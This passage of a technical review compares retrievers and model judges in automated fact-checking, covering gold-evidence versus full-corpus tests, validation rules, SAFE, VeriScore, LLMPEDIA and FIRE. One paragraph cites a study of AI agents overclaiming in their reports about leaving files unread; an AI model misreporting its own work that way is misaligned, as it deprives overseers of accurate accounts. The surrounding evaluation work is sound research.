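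Training on the annotators' articles alone did not help. With the resulting retriever, 53% of verdicts on AVeriTeC were correct, one point lower than with plain Contriever. Some of these articles concern a related person or thing that neither the claim nor the question mentions, so the encoder has no way to learn the connection. Treating every other article as unhelpful probably also did harm, since many may have contained useful evidence.

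Even CFR often missed the article that annotators had used. Each question came with about 500 candidate passages, to which Sriram and colleagues had added that article. CFR ranked a passage from it in the top ten for 59% of the questions, compared with 50% for plain Contriever. Because the article was always among the candidates, the other 41% are ranking failures, though other passages may sometimes have served equally well.

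### The same systems on four datasets

A retriever trained on one kind of text may do badly on another. The standard evidence is BEIR, a 2021 benchmark of 18 collections that were new to the retrievers it tested. According to Usmanova and colleagues' summary, BM25 beat dense retrievers trained on MS MARCO on most of the collections. Current dense retrievers are much stronger, so the result shows the risk of unfamiliar text more than it shows which retriever to choose today.

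An August 2026 study by Usmanova and colleagues extends the comparison to complete fact-checkers. They tested nine models on four datasets, ranging from random guessing to two leading AVeriTeC systems, SANCTUARY and the 2025 competition winner, AIC CTU. The table gives the share of gold evidence among the top five and the top 20 results. TF-IDF is a word-matching formula that, like BM25, gives rare words more weight.

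| Dataset | Corpus | TF-IDF: top 5 / top 20 | BM25: top 5 / top 20 | SANCTUARY: top 5 / top 20 | AIC CTU: top 5 / top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 32,818 web documents | 0.126 / 0.126 | 0.117 / 0.117 | 0.077 / 0.169 | 0.075 / 0.079 |
| SciFact | 5,183 abstracts | 0.217 / 0.805 | 0.213 / 0.746 | 0.650 / 0.680 | 0.731 / 0.745 |
| ClimateCheck | 394,269 abstracts | 0.080 / 0.207 | 0.065 / 0.180 | 0.116 / 0.260 | 0.102 / 0.123 |
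| ClimateFEVER | 5,240 Wikipedia pages | 0.138 / 0.343 | 0.100 / 0.284 | 0.193 / 0.303 | 0.243 / 0.345 |

No retriever leads on every dataset and at every number of passages retrieved. On SciFact, a dataset of expert-written scientific claims, AIC CTU found 73% of the evidence in its top five passages, against 22% for TF-IDF, but TF-IDF was ahead in the top 20. On AVeriTeC, TF-IDF led in the top five and SANCTUARY in the top 20. The best retriever for a fact-checker could therefore depend on whether its judge receives five passages or 20.

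The SciFact gap may be partly an artefact. TF-IDF's first five results contributed 22 points of recall, and its next five contributed 27. A working retriever puts its best matches first, so the next five should contribute less. BM25 shows the same pattern on SciFact, but neither method shows it on the two climate datasets. Something may have gone wrong with word matching on SciFact, in which case TF-IDF's recall of 0.217 from its first five results understates how well word matching can perform.

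The AVeriTeC row is hard to compare with the others because it uses a different measure of relevance. On the other datasets, a result counts as relevant if annotators marked it as evidence. AVeriTeC's gold evidence consists of questions and answers, so a result counts if its text is similar enough to one of them according to METEOR, a score based largely on shared words. This may favour retrievers that match words.

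The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Ullrich and Drchal (2025) report in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* that the organisers' baseline beat AIC CTU by 0.50 to 0.41 on the old METEOR-based score in the 2025 competition. On the new score, for which a language model compares the facts in the evidence, AIC CTU beat the baseline by 0.33 to 0.20.

Another oddity in the AVeriTeC row is that the recall of both word-matching retrievers stays exactly the same from five results to 20. Usmanova and colleagues attribute this to most claims having only one gold document. But that doesn't explain why no more gold documents were found, since one missing from the first five results could still appear among the next 15.

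Both dense systems that did poorly on AVeriTeC were built for it, according to their own papers. Usmanova and colleagues suggest that the systems did poorly because they were built for encyclopedic claims like FEVER's, a confusion that may come from the competition's name, FEVER 8. Differences in vocabulary don't explain the pattern well either, since the word overlap between claims and gold evidence is about the same in SciFact (0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1) as in AVeriTeC (0.093).

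The change of corpus is a more likely cause. In the competition, each claim came with its own collection of web pages, whereas Usmanova and colleagues describe one corpus of 32,818 documents for AVeriTeC. AIC CTU picks the 40 passages closest to the claim and keeps ten, favouring those that differ from one another. This design may also explain why its recall hardly rises after the first ten results. Usmanova and colleagues attribute AIC CTU's weak results on ClimateCheck, the largest of the four, to the size of the corpus.

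None of these studies compares general-purpose with fine-tuned retrievers. Ullrich and Drchal used the embedding model mxbai-embed-large-v1, and Dharamvaram and Hakak used snowflake-arctic-embed-m-v2.0 after a first search with BM25. Neither team describes fine-tuning its model. The fine-tuned models in Usmanova and colleagues' study are classifiers that predict a verdict from the claim's wording without retrieving evidence. One of them, Longformer, had the highest accuracy on ClimateCheck at 62%, while AIC CTU reached 40% and SANCTUARY 37%.

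Better retrieval didn't always lead to better verdicts. AIC CTU found more of SciFact's evidence in its top five results than SANCTUARY did, but it labelled 57% of the claims correctly, compared with 70% for SANCTUARY. The two systems also use different judges and pass them different amounts of text.

The gains from gold evidence are a cleaner measure because the judge stays the same. For the two Llama models, the gains were 14 to 16 points on AVeriTeC, 18 to 19 on SciFact, 14 to 15 on ClimateCheck and 20 to 22 on ClimateFEVER. They were largest on ClimateFEVER, where a claim typically needs two to five passages. These gains are over word matching, so a checker with a better retriever has less to gain.

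Searching again closed only part of the accuracy gap between retrieved and gold evidence. When Claude Opus 4.8 could request a second round of results, it did so for about a quarter of 63 AVeriTeC claims. Its correct verdicts rose from 24 to 30, compared with 55 when it was given the gold evidence. On 55 ClimateCheck claims, correct verdicts fell from 33 to 31 with the second round.

### When a general-purpose retriever has already seen fact-checks

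The line between general-purpose and fine-tuned retrievers is not always clear. Developers train embedding models on large mixtures of paired texts. If a mixture includes FEVER's claims and their evidence, the model learns to match claims with Wikipedia passages, much as a retriever fine-tuned on FEVER does. People who use the model without further training will still call it general-purpose.

This distorts comparisons by making further training on FEVER appear to add little, because the model has already had most of the benefit. It also makes a high score on FEVER look like success on unfamiliar text when it is not. The problem can extend to related datasets. Usmanova and colleagues found a few ClimateFEVER claims in FEVER's training set. They removed the duplicates, but a model trained on FEVER could still have an advantage on ClimateFEVER, since both datasets take their evidence from Wikipedia.

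Both AVeriTeC teams appear to have used their embedding models as released, so any exposure to FEVER would have come from the developers' training data. If that data included FEVER, Usmanova and colleagues would be partly right to describe the retrievers as trained on encyclopedic claims, though for a different reason.

### Where fine-tuning pays

CFR is the best evidence for fine-tuning, because the comparison uses the same model before and after training. It supports fine-tuning when a first search finds useful passages but the retriever ranks them below others that only share the claim's topic. In that case, a retriever trained on general search questions is worth trying first, because it gave most of the same improvement in verdicts without fact-checking data.

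Fine-tuning the retriever can help much less when the checker searches only the subject's page, because it retrieves a large part of that page anyway. Fine-tuning also can't supply text that the corpus lacks, and the LIMIT results suggest that it does little for queries that need unusual combinations of documents.

Specialised corpora probably offer the most room for improvement. On ClimateCheck, none of the retrievers found more than 12% of the gold evidence in their top five results, and the dataset's social-media claims share few words with the abstracts. Usmanova and colleagues recommend training retrievers on text from the field for such datasets. They cite the 2025 ClimateCheck competition as a case where this helped, but they didn't fine-tune a retriever themselves. It is also unclear whether larger, newer embedding models would gain as much from training as Contriever, a small model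 from 2021.

Training a retriever for fact-checking takes little compute. Sriram and colleagues trained CFR in about three hours on two GPUs, using roughly 17,000 labeled pairs of questions and passages. GPT-4 supplied most of the labels.

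## When a checker errs, did the search or the judge fail?

A checker can reach a wrong verdict because its retriever missed the relevant passage or because its judge misread it. Improving one component doesn't fix the other's errors, so builders need to know which is responsible for more wrong verdicts before they try to improve the checker. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that FActScore's checker had labelled wrongly with ChatGPT as the judge.

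| Cause of the wrong verdict | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| The retrieved passages held no direct evidence either way | 70% |
| Other passages distracted the judge | 17% |
| The claim depended on its context | 7% |
| The judge erred despite having the right passage | 3% |
| The human label was wrong | 3% |

Of the errors, 21 appear to be the retriever's and six the judge's, though the judge may also be at fault in some of the 21. This checker has only two labels, so its judge should answer "not supported" when the passages contain no support. Min and colleagues report that most of ChatGPT's errors were unsupported claims that it accepted. If that also holds for these 30, the judge accepted at least seven of the 21 claims without direct evidence, and a stricter judge would have rejected them after reading the same passages. Only better retrieval would have helped with true claims whose support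 wasn't retrieved. The sample doesn't show how many of the 21 were of each kind.

### One set of claims, two corpora

Pavlíček and colleagues separated search failures from judge failures by running the same checker on the same claims with two corpora, one in which the evidence is almost impossible to miss and one of realistic size. They used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a follow-up with claims designed to mislead checkers), and 100 from AVeriTeC. The judge was Qwen 3.5 with nine billion parameters.

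The small corpora contained only text that annotators had marked as evidence. FEVER's had 46 passages and FEVER 2.0's had 52, while each AVeriTeC claim had its own set of one to ten questions with the annotators' answers. The full corpora were 20.8 million two-sentence passages from Wikipedia and, for each AVeriTeC claim, an archive of web pages. The main version of the checker made one hybrid search per claim and reranked the results. Its dense encoder was trained without FEVER in its supervised data, so the retriever had no advantage on those claims.

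For each claim, the researchers recorded whether all the gold evidence was in the corpus, among the 40 candidates, and among the passages given to the judge. They also saved the judge's verdict before and after the program checked it.

### Wrong verdicts with the evidence in hand

In the small corpora, the judge received all the gold evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The checker still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. Annotators had labelled 34 of the claims it left undecided as supported or refuted, and the judge had all the gold evidence for 33 of these.

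The judge itself answered "undecided" for 15 of the 33. For the other 18, it gave a different verdict and the program overruled it. The judge's reply has to include a verdict, a stance and a confidence for each passage, and a written justification. The program then applies four validation rules and changes the verdict to undecided if the reply breaks one of them:

- **Stance alignment:** a supported or refuted verdict needs at least one passage that the judge marked the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
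- **Coverage:** for a supported verdict, the judge must report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- **Conflict declaration:** if the judge marks passages in opposite directions, its verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
- **Attribution review:** if a claim with a firm verdict contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the passages establish who said what, and when.

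One FEVER claim states that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The retriever found the sentence explaining that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim and wrote in its justification that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage had a supporting stance, the stance rule changed the verdict to undecided. The final answer was wrong even though the search found the right evidence and the judge interpreted it correctly.

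Five of the 18 cases follow this pattern. In all five, a program that derived the verdict from the stances would have produced the right label. The stance rule detected the contradiction but could only withdraw the verdict.

Attribution review did the most damage, withdrawing ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. It reviewed a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County because the claim contained "declared". It also reviewed a claim about Nigerian revenue going to "states" because it misclassified the noun as a verb of reporting.

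Across all 293 claims, the rules turned ten correct verdicts into wrong ones and five wrong verdicts into correct ones. Nine other verdicts were wrong both before and after. The number of correct verdicts rose by one on FEVER, stayed the same on FEVER 2.0, and fell from 71 to 65 on AVeriTeC. A program that answered "refuted" to every AVeriTeC claim would have got 66 right.

Pavlíček and colleagues accept that a trigger based on a list of verbs is a defect a designer could repair. But the accuracy score alone would have made the judge look too cautious. *R2VC* (2026), which describes another fact-checker, has an error label for this kind of caution, used when the system has the right answer but too little confidence to give it. Failed retrieval and misread evidence have separate labels.

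For most of the 15 claims that the judge itself left undecided, the issue is how much proof a verdict needs. For example, one passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film. The annotators accepted this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film, but the judge did not. The judge's decision is defensible because a film can be both, much as FEVER's own guidance allows for Shakira to hold two citizenships.

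For four AVeriTeC claims, the passages showed that the story came from a satirical or fake news source, but the judge objected that they contained nothing about the event itself. Glockner and colleagues found that professional fact-checkers do refute claims on such grounds. Four other claims needed a further step, such as calculating a percentage from two counts. Claude proposed these explanations and no one checked them independently, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

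*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) describes a similar tendency, which it calls "overcautiousness", in a judge with one billion parameters. The judge rejected claims because the evidence didn't explicitly cover every part of them. It also accepted claims merely because they shared words with the text, so making it stricter or more lenient across the board would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

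### The same claims against the full corpora

With the full corpora, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy: small / full | Supported and refuted claims labelled correctly: small / full | Undecided claims labelled correctly: small / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% / 62.0% | 57 / 56 of 66 | 24 / 6 of 34 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% / 57.0% | 44 / 45 of 62 | 25 / 8 of 31 |
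| AVeriTeC | 65.0% / 36.0% | 59 / 34 of 87 | 6 / 1 of 7 |

AVeriTeC's other six claims have conflicting evidence. With so few claims, the size of each drop is uncertain. On FEVER 2.0, for example, the 95% interval runs from 4 to 30 points.

In the larger corpus, hybrid search gave the judge complete evidence for 54 of the 66 FEVER claims that had annotated evidence, down from 65 in the small corpus, but the checker labelled only one fewer of these claims correctly. BM25 retrieved complete evidence for only 43, yet overall accuracy on FEVER was 66% with BM25, four points higher than with hybrid search. The judge may have relied on its memory or on evidence that the annotators had not recorded.

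Almost all of the loss on the two Wikipedia datasets fell on undecided claims. For 39 of these 65 claims, the small corpora held nothing on the subject, and the checker labelled 38 of them correctly. For the other 26, the corpus contained evidence for a closely related claim, and the checker labelled only 11 correctly. The judge rarely gave a firm verdict based on passages about another subject, but it often did so when the passages were on the right subject and didn't settle the claim. With the full Wikipedia, which has pages on the subjects of all these claims, the checker made 51 errors on undecided claims, and 48 of them were firm verdicts.

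Some of these firm verdicts may be right, because FEVER's annotators missed some evidence in Wikipedia. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified the verdicts. If most are wrong, this is a serious weakness for checking text written by models. In *LLMPEDIA*, about 30% of the claims were undecided even when the subject had a Wikipedia page. A judge that gives firm verdicts on such claims will mark fabrications as supported or true statements as refuted.

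On AVeriTeC, coverage was a large part of the problem. Of the 99 claims whose annotators had cited web pages, only 39 had every cited page in the archive, and the judge received text from every cited page for six. Missing pages don't explain the whole loss, because correct verdicts also fell from 26 to 13 for the 39 claims with all their pages. For the other 60, they fell from 38 to 23.

The evidence also differed in form, because the small corpora contained annotators' answers, which sometimes stated the fact-checkers' conclusion, while the full ones contained ordinary web text. The 29-point drop therefore combines the effects of missing pages, failed searches and evidence that was harder to interpret.

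The next table follows the gold evidence for each wrongly labelled claim that had any, and shows where it was lost.

| What happened to the gold evidence | Errors, small corpora | Errors, full corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Some of it was not in the corpus | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find all of it | 0 | 28 |
| The checker found it but left some out of the final passages | 2 | 3 |
| The judge received it all and the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
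| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

Nearly every error with the small corpora came after retrieval, but when the same judge checked the same claims against the full corpora, more than two thirds of errors involved missing evidence. A finding that the judge or the search is the weak point therefore applies only to the corpus used in the test.

Missing evidence also isn't necessarily the cause of an error, since the checker labelled 23 AVeriTeC claims correctly without all their cited pages. But the count of 20 may overstate the judge's share of the errors, because the full-corpus test for AVeriTeC required only one passage from each cited page, and that passage may not have been the relevant one.

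### Searching again

Pavlíček and colleagues also tried three ways of searching more persistently. In one, the model decided whether the passages were sufficient and could start another search. In another, it generated up to three questions about the claim and searched for answers to each. The third was an agent that chose its own search methods, read the results and selected the passages for the judge.

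| Method, full corpora | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | about 1 |
| Check whether the passages suffice | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Write questions first | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | about 4.6 |
| Agent | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7 to 10.9 |

None of them recovered more than a small part of the loss. The single search had missed complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims, but neither of the first two methods listed below "One search" in the table raised the number of claims with complete evidence by more than two on any dataset.

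The agent gave the judge complete evidence for 43 FEVER claims, compared with 54 for the single search. It had found complete evidence for 48 but left some of it out of its final selection. The agent was still more accurate on FEVER because it labelled 12 of the 34 undecided claims correctly, compared with six for the single search.

Differences of a few points mean little here. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single search, the judge received the same input for 292 of the 293 claims but changed its verdict on 32. Accuracy changed by two to five points, even though they had set the model to produce deterministic output. In a later run designed to reduce this variation, checking whether the passages were sufficient scored one to four points higher than a single search, and the other two methods again showed no clear gain.

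The researchers had also used all 293 claims while developing the system, which could have favoured some components over others, so they compared the single search and the agent on 714 new Wikipedia claims. The single search was right on 55.7% and the agent on 54.2%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from the agent being 5.2 points worse to 2.1 points better, so a large gain from the agent on Wikipedia is unlikely. They ran no such test for AVeriTeC, where the agent's six-point lead has an interval from 3 points worse to 15 better. A larger model might also search more effectively.

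Retrieval was weaker on the new claims. The single search found complete evidence for 75% of the FEVER claims that had any evidence and about 60% of the FEVER 2.0 claims, compared with 82% and 89% in the original set. Undecided claims were still a weakness, with 67 of 238 labelled correctly.

### Why gold evidence can help so much

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, because gold evidence raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 points. This is compatible with the small-corpus results, because Usmanova and colleagues measured how many errors gold evidence removes, while Pavlíček and colleagues examined the errors that remain. Once retrieval has succeeded, almost any remaining error must come from the judge or the validation rules. Gold evidence raises the ceiling $kr$ to nearly 1 but doesn't correct the judge's own errors.

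Pavlíček and colleagues' results also show a large gain from gold evidence if one compares the small corpora with the full ones, with accuracy rising 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. On the Wikipedia datasets, however, nearly all of the gain came from undecided claims rather than from claims that had evidence to find. For the undecided claims, the small corpora often removed the passages that had led the judge to a firm verdict.

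Gold evidence can therefore help by supplying missing text or by keeping misleading text away from the judge, and we can't tell which happened from a single accuracy figure. Misleading text seems to hurt strong judges too, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on AVeriTeC with retrieved passages than with the claim alone. Accuracy for each label would help separate the two effects. If gold evidence mainly improves verdicts on undecided claims, a retriever that finds more passages may not produce the same gain.

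Label errors limit both studies. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 wrong verdicts, and both attributed 38% of them to a mistaken or debatable label. The two models agreed only moderately, and no human checked their decisions. The researchers treat differences under about five points as possible noise.

Giving the judge the whole document also takes retrieval out of the comparison. *Peerify* does this with claims extracted from research papers, so the correct label is always "supported". OpenAI's o4-mini labelled 86.6% of the claims correctly when it read the entire paper and 90.4% when it read passages chosen by dense retrieval and reranking. The two samples differ slightly because the whole-paper test excluded papers too long for the model. Still, the model did no better with the whole paper, so failed searches probably don't explain most of its errors on these claims.

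### Judging whether the passages are sufficient

Gold evidence is an imperfect measure of what the judge needed, because other passages may settle the same claim. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assess the retrieved text directly. In their study of question answering, a context is sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definite, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to identify the country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

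This definition requires neither gold passages nor a known answer. It also doesn't require the text to be true, so a context containing a clear mistake can be sufficient. In fact-checking, passages would be sufficient if they permitted a firm verdict, whether or not the corpus was right.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and contexts by whether the context was sufficient to answer the question, then tested whether models could reproduce the labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the labels 93% of the time when given one worked example. The researchers then used it to sort questions from three datasets. It classified 55.4% of the contexts as insufficient in Musique, whose questions require several facts.

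They then found that larger models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did well with sufficient context but often gave wrong answers instead of declining when it was insufficient. Smaller models often erred or declined even with sufficient context. Pavlíček and colleagues' judge had both problems, leaving claims undecided when it had complete evidence and giving firm verdicts on claims that annotators thought Wikipedia couldn't settle.

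A checker that returns "undecided" whenever a sufficiency test fails would discard many correct answers, because the leading models that Joren and colleagues tested still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency rating with the model's confidence to decide when it should answer. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. Training the small model Mistral 3 to use sufficiency information made it decline more often, but it also gave fewer correct answers.

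### Different judges, same evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by giving ten models the same passages for each of the 293 claims. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% on FEVER, 60% to 80% on FEVER 2.0 and 48% to 72% on AVeriTeC, and no model was best on all three.

Larger models did not consistently leave fewer claims undecided. Of the 215 claims labeled supported or refuted, the nine-billion-parameter judge left 17 undecided, the fewest of the ten judges. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters left 37 undecided, and one with 122 billion left 28. The most any judge left undecided was 82. The researchers didn't check whether the passages contained the gold evidence, so some of these undecided verdicts may have been justified.

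The effect of the validation rules also varied across judges, from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of 15, in a test that didn't include attribution review. The judge that lost 15 often returned "supported" while reporting that the evidence covered too little of the claim, which triggered the coverage rule. Eight of the ten judges made the same kind of mistake as in the Labor Day example, giving at least one verdict that contradicted their own assessment of the passages.

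Frontier models also differ in how strictly they grade. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade answers against lists of required statements, and some models were consistently stricter than others. Agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The task involved no retrieval, but differences in strictness would also change how many claims a model flags when fact-checking.

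A single strong judge can be fairly consistent with itself, though it can also make the same mistake every time. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports by AI agents eight times each, deciding whether the agent had admitted to leaving files unread. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports. Two verdicts on the same report would therefore differ less than 5% of the time, compared with 7% to 11% when Pavlíček and colleagues repeated their single search. The tasks are too different to attribute the gap to the stronger model alone.

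Taking a majority vote among several judges works best when they make different mistakes. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test, at least seven of the ten judges left the same 26 supported or refuted claims undecided, so a majority vote would have got those claims wrong.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures this overlap for ten judges choosing the better of two model responses. Their errors were so similar that the ten votes carried as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for $n$ votes with an average correlation $\rho$ is

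$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

so a correlation of only about 0.2 is enough to reduce ten votes to 3.5. Judges in fact-checking may overlap more or less than this. They also share whatever the retriever missed, and adding more judges can't correct that.

People also disagree over the same evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) notes that AVeriTeC's annotators reached a kappa of 0.619 on their verdicts, with no separate figure for each label. It also finds that model judges use the undecided and conflicting labels too rarely. This is the opposite of the overcaution on supported and refuted claims, but the nine-billion-parameter model showed both faults.

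## Does searching the open web remove the limit?

A larger corpus might supply a passage that a smaller one lacks, which adding judges can't do. In 2024 Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). Like FActScore, it splits an answer into claims, but it checks them with Google searches instead of a Wikipedia page.

SAFE first rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with its title. A language model then discards claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes search queries one after another, five by default, and labels the claim as supported or not based on the combined results.

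### Comparing SAFE with people

The DeepMind researchers compared SAFE's labels with human labels for about 16,000 claims. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the labels matched on 72% of the claims, and SAFE was right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements. If that sample is typical, and the matching labels were all correct, SAFE was right on about 93% of the claims and the human labelers were right on at most 79%.

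The DeepMind paper called this "superhuman" performance. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, objected that the word might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. A more serious problem is that SAFE and the human annotators had different evidence. As Song and colleagues point out, DeepMind tested SAFE only on the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected, and the annotators of those biographies could use only Wikipedia. If a true fact was on the web but missing from Wikipedia, an annotator was right to mark it unsupported and SAFE was right to mark it supported. That disagreement counts as a win for SAFE if it is judged by whether the claim is true, so the 76% partly reflects gaps in Wikipedia.

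Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. Three annotators with full internet access labelled 786 claims from biographies, and the majority label counted as correct. The table compares three checkers with those labels. BAFE is the researchers' own checker.

| Checker | Where it looks | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
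|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

SAFE matched the annotators on 114 more claims than FActScore did, but not all of that gain comes from searching the open web, because other Wikipedia pages support some of the claims that FActScore rejects. For example, the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't mention that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's page does.

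BAFE did better than SAFE with at most a fifth of the searches. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because a Wikipedia page gives the judge more context than the short extracts that Google returns, and because SAFE's five searches often bring back duplicates or distracting text. A weakness of BAFE's design is that it searches the web for every claim the Wikipedia page doesn't support, including those the page contradicts, and one web page that repeats the error is then enough for the claim to pass. The agreement figures don't show how often this happened.

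### Searching only for claims that can be checked

Song and colleagues designed VeriScore for answers that mix facts with opinions, advice and stories. FActScore and SAFE turn nearly everything in an answer into claims, so a model can lose points for personal details that no website confirms, such as somebody's grandfather having assembled a television.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each of which describes a single event or state with the times, places and other details needed to identify it. The extracting model works through the answer one sentence at a time, with up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence as context. This lets it replace "he" with a name during extraction, so it doesn't need SAFE's separate rewriting step. VeriScore also drops SAFE's relevance filter. When Song and colleagues tested the filter on 211 claims, it removed 11% of them, and more than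 half of the removed claims were relevant.

Three annotators compared the claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from 120 texts, and preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. VeriScore also adapts to the kind of text. It extracted 2.31 claims per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from non-fiction books, and 0.03 when GPT-4 wrote fiction.

Each claim then serves as a single Google query. The judge reads the titles, links and short extracts of up to ten results, without opening the pages. The final score combines accuracy with length. If $S$ of an answer's $|C|$ claims have support, then

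$$P=\frac{S}{|C|},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $K$ is the median number of claims that the tested models make in answers of that type. For biographies $K$ was 26. An answer with ten claims, all supported, would score 0.56, while one with 26 supported claims out of 40 would score 0.79. Song and colleagues accept that rewarding length in this way is debatable.

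Leaving out opinions raises measured coverage without adding anything to the corpus, because it removes claims that no source could settle. But a claim can be verifiable in form even when no evidence about it exists. Google's first ten results still left 42% of VeriScore's 320 test claims undecided.

### LLMPEDIA's selected websites

To search the web broadly while avoiding its worst pages, Saeed and Razniewski gave 133 websites a quality score from 0 to 100 for *LLMPEDIA*. *Encyclopaedia Britannica* scored 100, the news agency Reuters 94 and the health site WebMD 72. The checker searches for the subject's name and reads up to three pages from sites that score at least 60. It excludes Wikipedia, social media and AI answer engines.

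Sites that aren't on the list automatically score 70 if their addresses end in .edu, .gov or .org, and anyone can register a .org address. The rule helps with organisations that have their own informative websites, but it also gives an unknown pressure group's .org site a score nearly as high as WebMD's.

Of the 1,000 randomly chosen subjects, 433 had no Wikipedia page. The checker found usable web evidence for 311 of these, or 71.8%. On those 311 subjects, it marked 57.6% of the claims as supported, 0.6% as refuted and 41.8% as undecided.

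To see what this adds across the whole sample, we again assume that every article contributes the same number of claims, and we count claims without evidence as undecided.

| Evidence | Supported | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject's Wikipedia page | 38.8% | 0.7% | 60.5% |
| Selected websites only | 44.0% | 0.5% | 55.4% |
| Wikipedia page, or selected websites if there is none | 56.7% | 0.9% | 42.4% |

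Adding the websites raises the supported share by 18 percentage points and the refuted share by only 0.2. The web tier therefore prevents many wrong flags by a checker that follows the missing-support rule, but it barely helps one that follows the contradiction rule. As with Wikipedia, the low refuted share doesn't show that few of the claims are false. Some of the refutations are also doubtful, since a human expert agreed with only seven of the ten that Saeed and Razniewski checked.

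The websites work better as a supplement to Wikipedia than as a replacement. On 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects, Wikipedia supported 86.0% of GPT-5-mini's claims, while the selected websites supported 76.3%. Three general pages about a famous subject apparently contain fewer of the relevant facts than one long encyclopedia article.

Checking the same subject against both Wikipedia and the web would settle more claims than the last row of the table suggests. In the article on the annual computational linguistics meeting, for example, *LLMPEDIA*'s web tier supported five of the six claims that Wikipedia had left undecided. The checker also searches only for the subject's name. Searching for each claim, as SAFE does, might find pages that this search misses.

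### What extra searches buy

SAFE makes the same number of searches for every claim, however easy. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lets the judge decide when to search. The judge first either gives a verdict from memory or writes a query. After each search it chooses again, until it is confident or reaches a fixed limit.

Xie and colleagues compared SAFE, FIRE, and a version of FIRE that could not search on three sets of claims. All three systems used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table gives each system's F1 for detecting false claims.

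| Claims | SAFE | FIRE | FIRE without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA (233 claims) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| FELM-WK (184 claims) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| BingCheck (142 claims) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Searching clearly helped on FacTool-QA, which seems to contain more obscure facts. On the other two sets, GPT-4o did at least as well without searching. SAFE's searches for the 559 claims cost $2.93 and FIRE's cost $0.60, with little difference in accuracy.

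The researchers also forced FIRE to search more, using the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 631 claims from a fourth set, Factcheck-Bench. Requiring at least one search nearly doubled the search cost, from $0.44 to $0.83, and left the F1 for false claims at 0.67. Requiring two lowered the F1 to 0.64. Xie and colleagues conclude that most claims are simple enough to judge without much searching, and that additional results can interfere with the judgment.

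This conclusion may not apply to the claims that matter most here. When preparing Factcheck-Bench and BingCheck, the researchers dropped every claim that the original annotators had labelled "not supported" and kept only those that evidence refuted or at least partly supported. The dropped claims, for which annotators had found no evidence, would have been the hardest test of persistent searching. Insufficient or inaccurate outside evidence was the most common cause of the 135 errors the researchers examined on the three comparison sets, accounting for 30 of them.

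### When the web has the answer but the checker doesn't use it

Web coverage should be close to complete for the more than 6,000 political claims that DeVerna and colleagues used, because PolitiFact had published an article online about each one. Even so, built-in search tools only moderately improved how well models from OpenAI and Google rated the claims. Giving models summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised F1 by an average of 233% across all the models tested.

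Those summaries contained the verdict, but a search could also have returned the article that gave the verdict. Either the search tools often failed to return that article or the models failed to follow it. The models were from early 2025 and used default search settings, and newer ones may search better.

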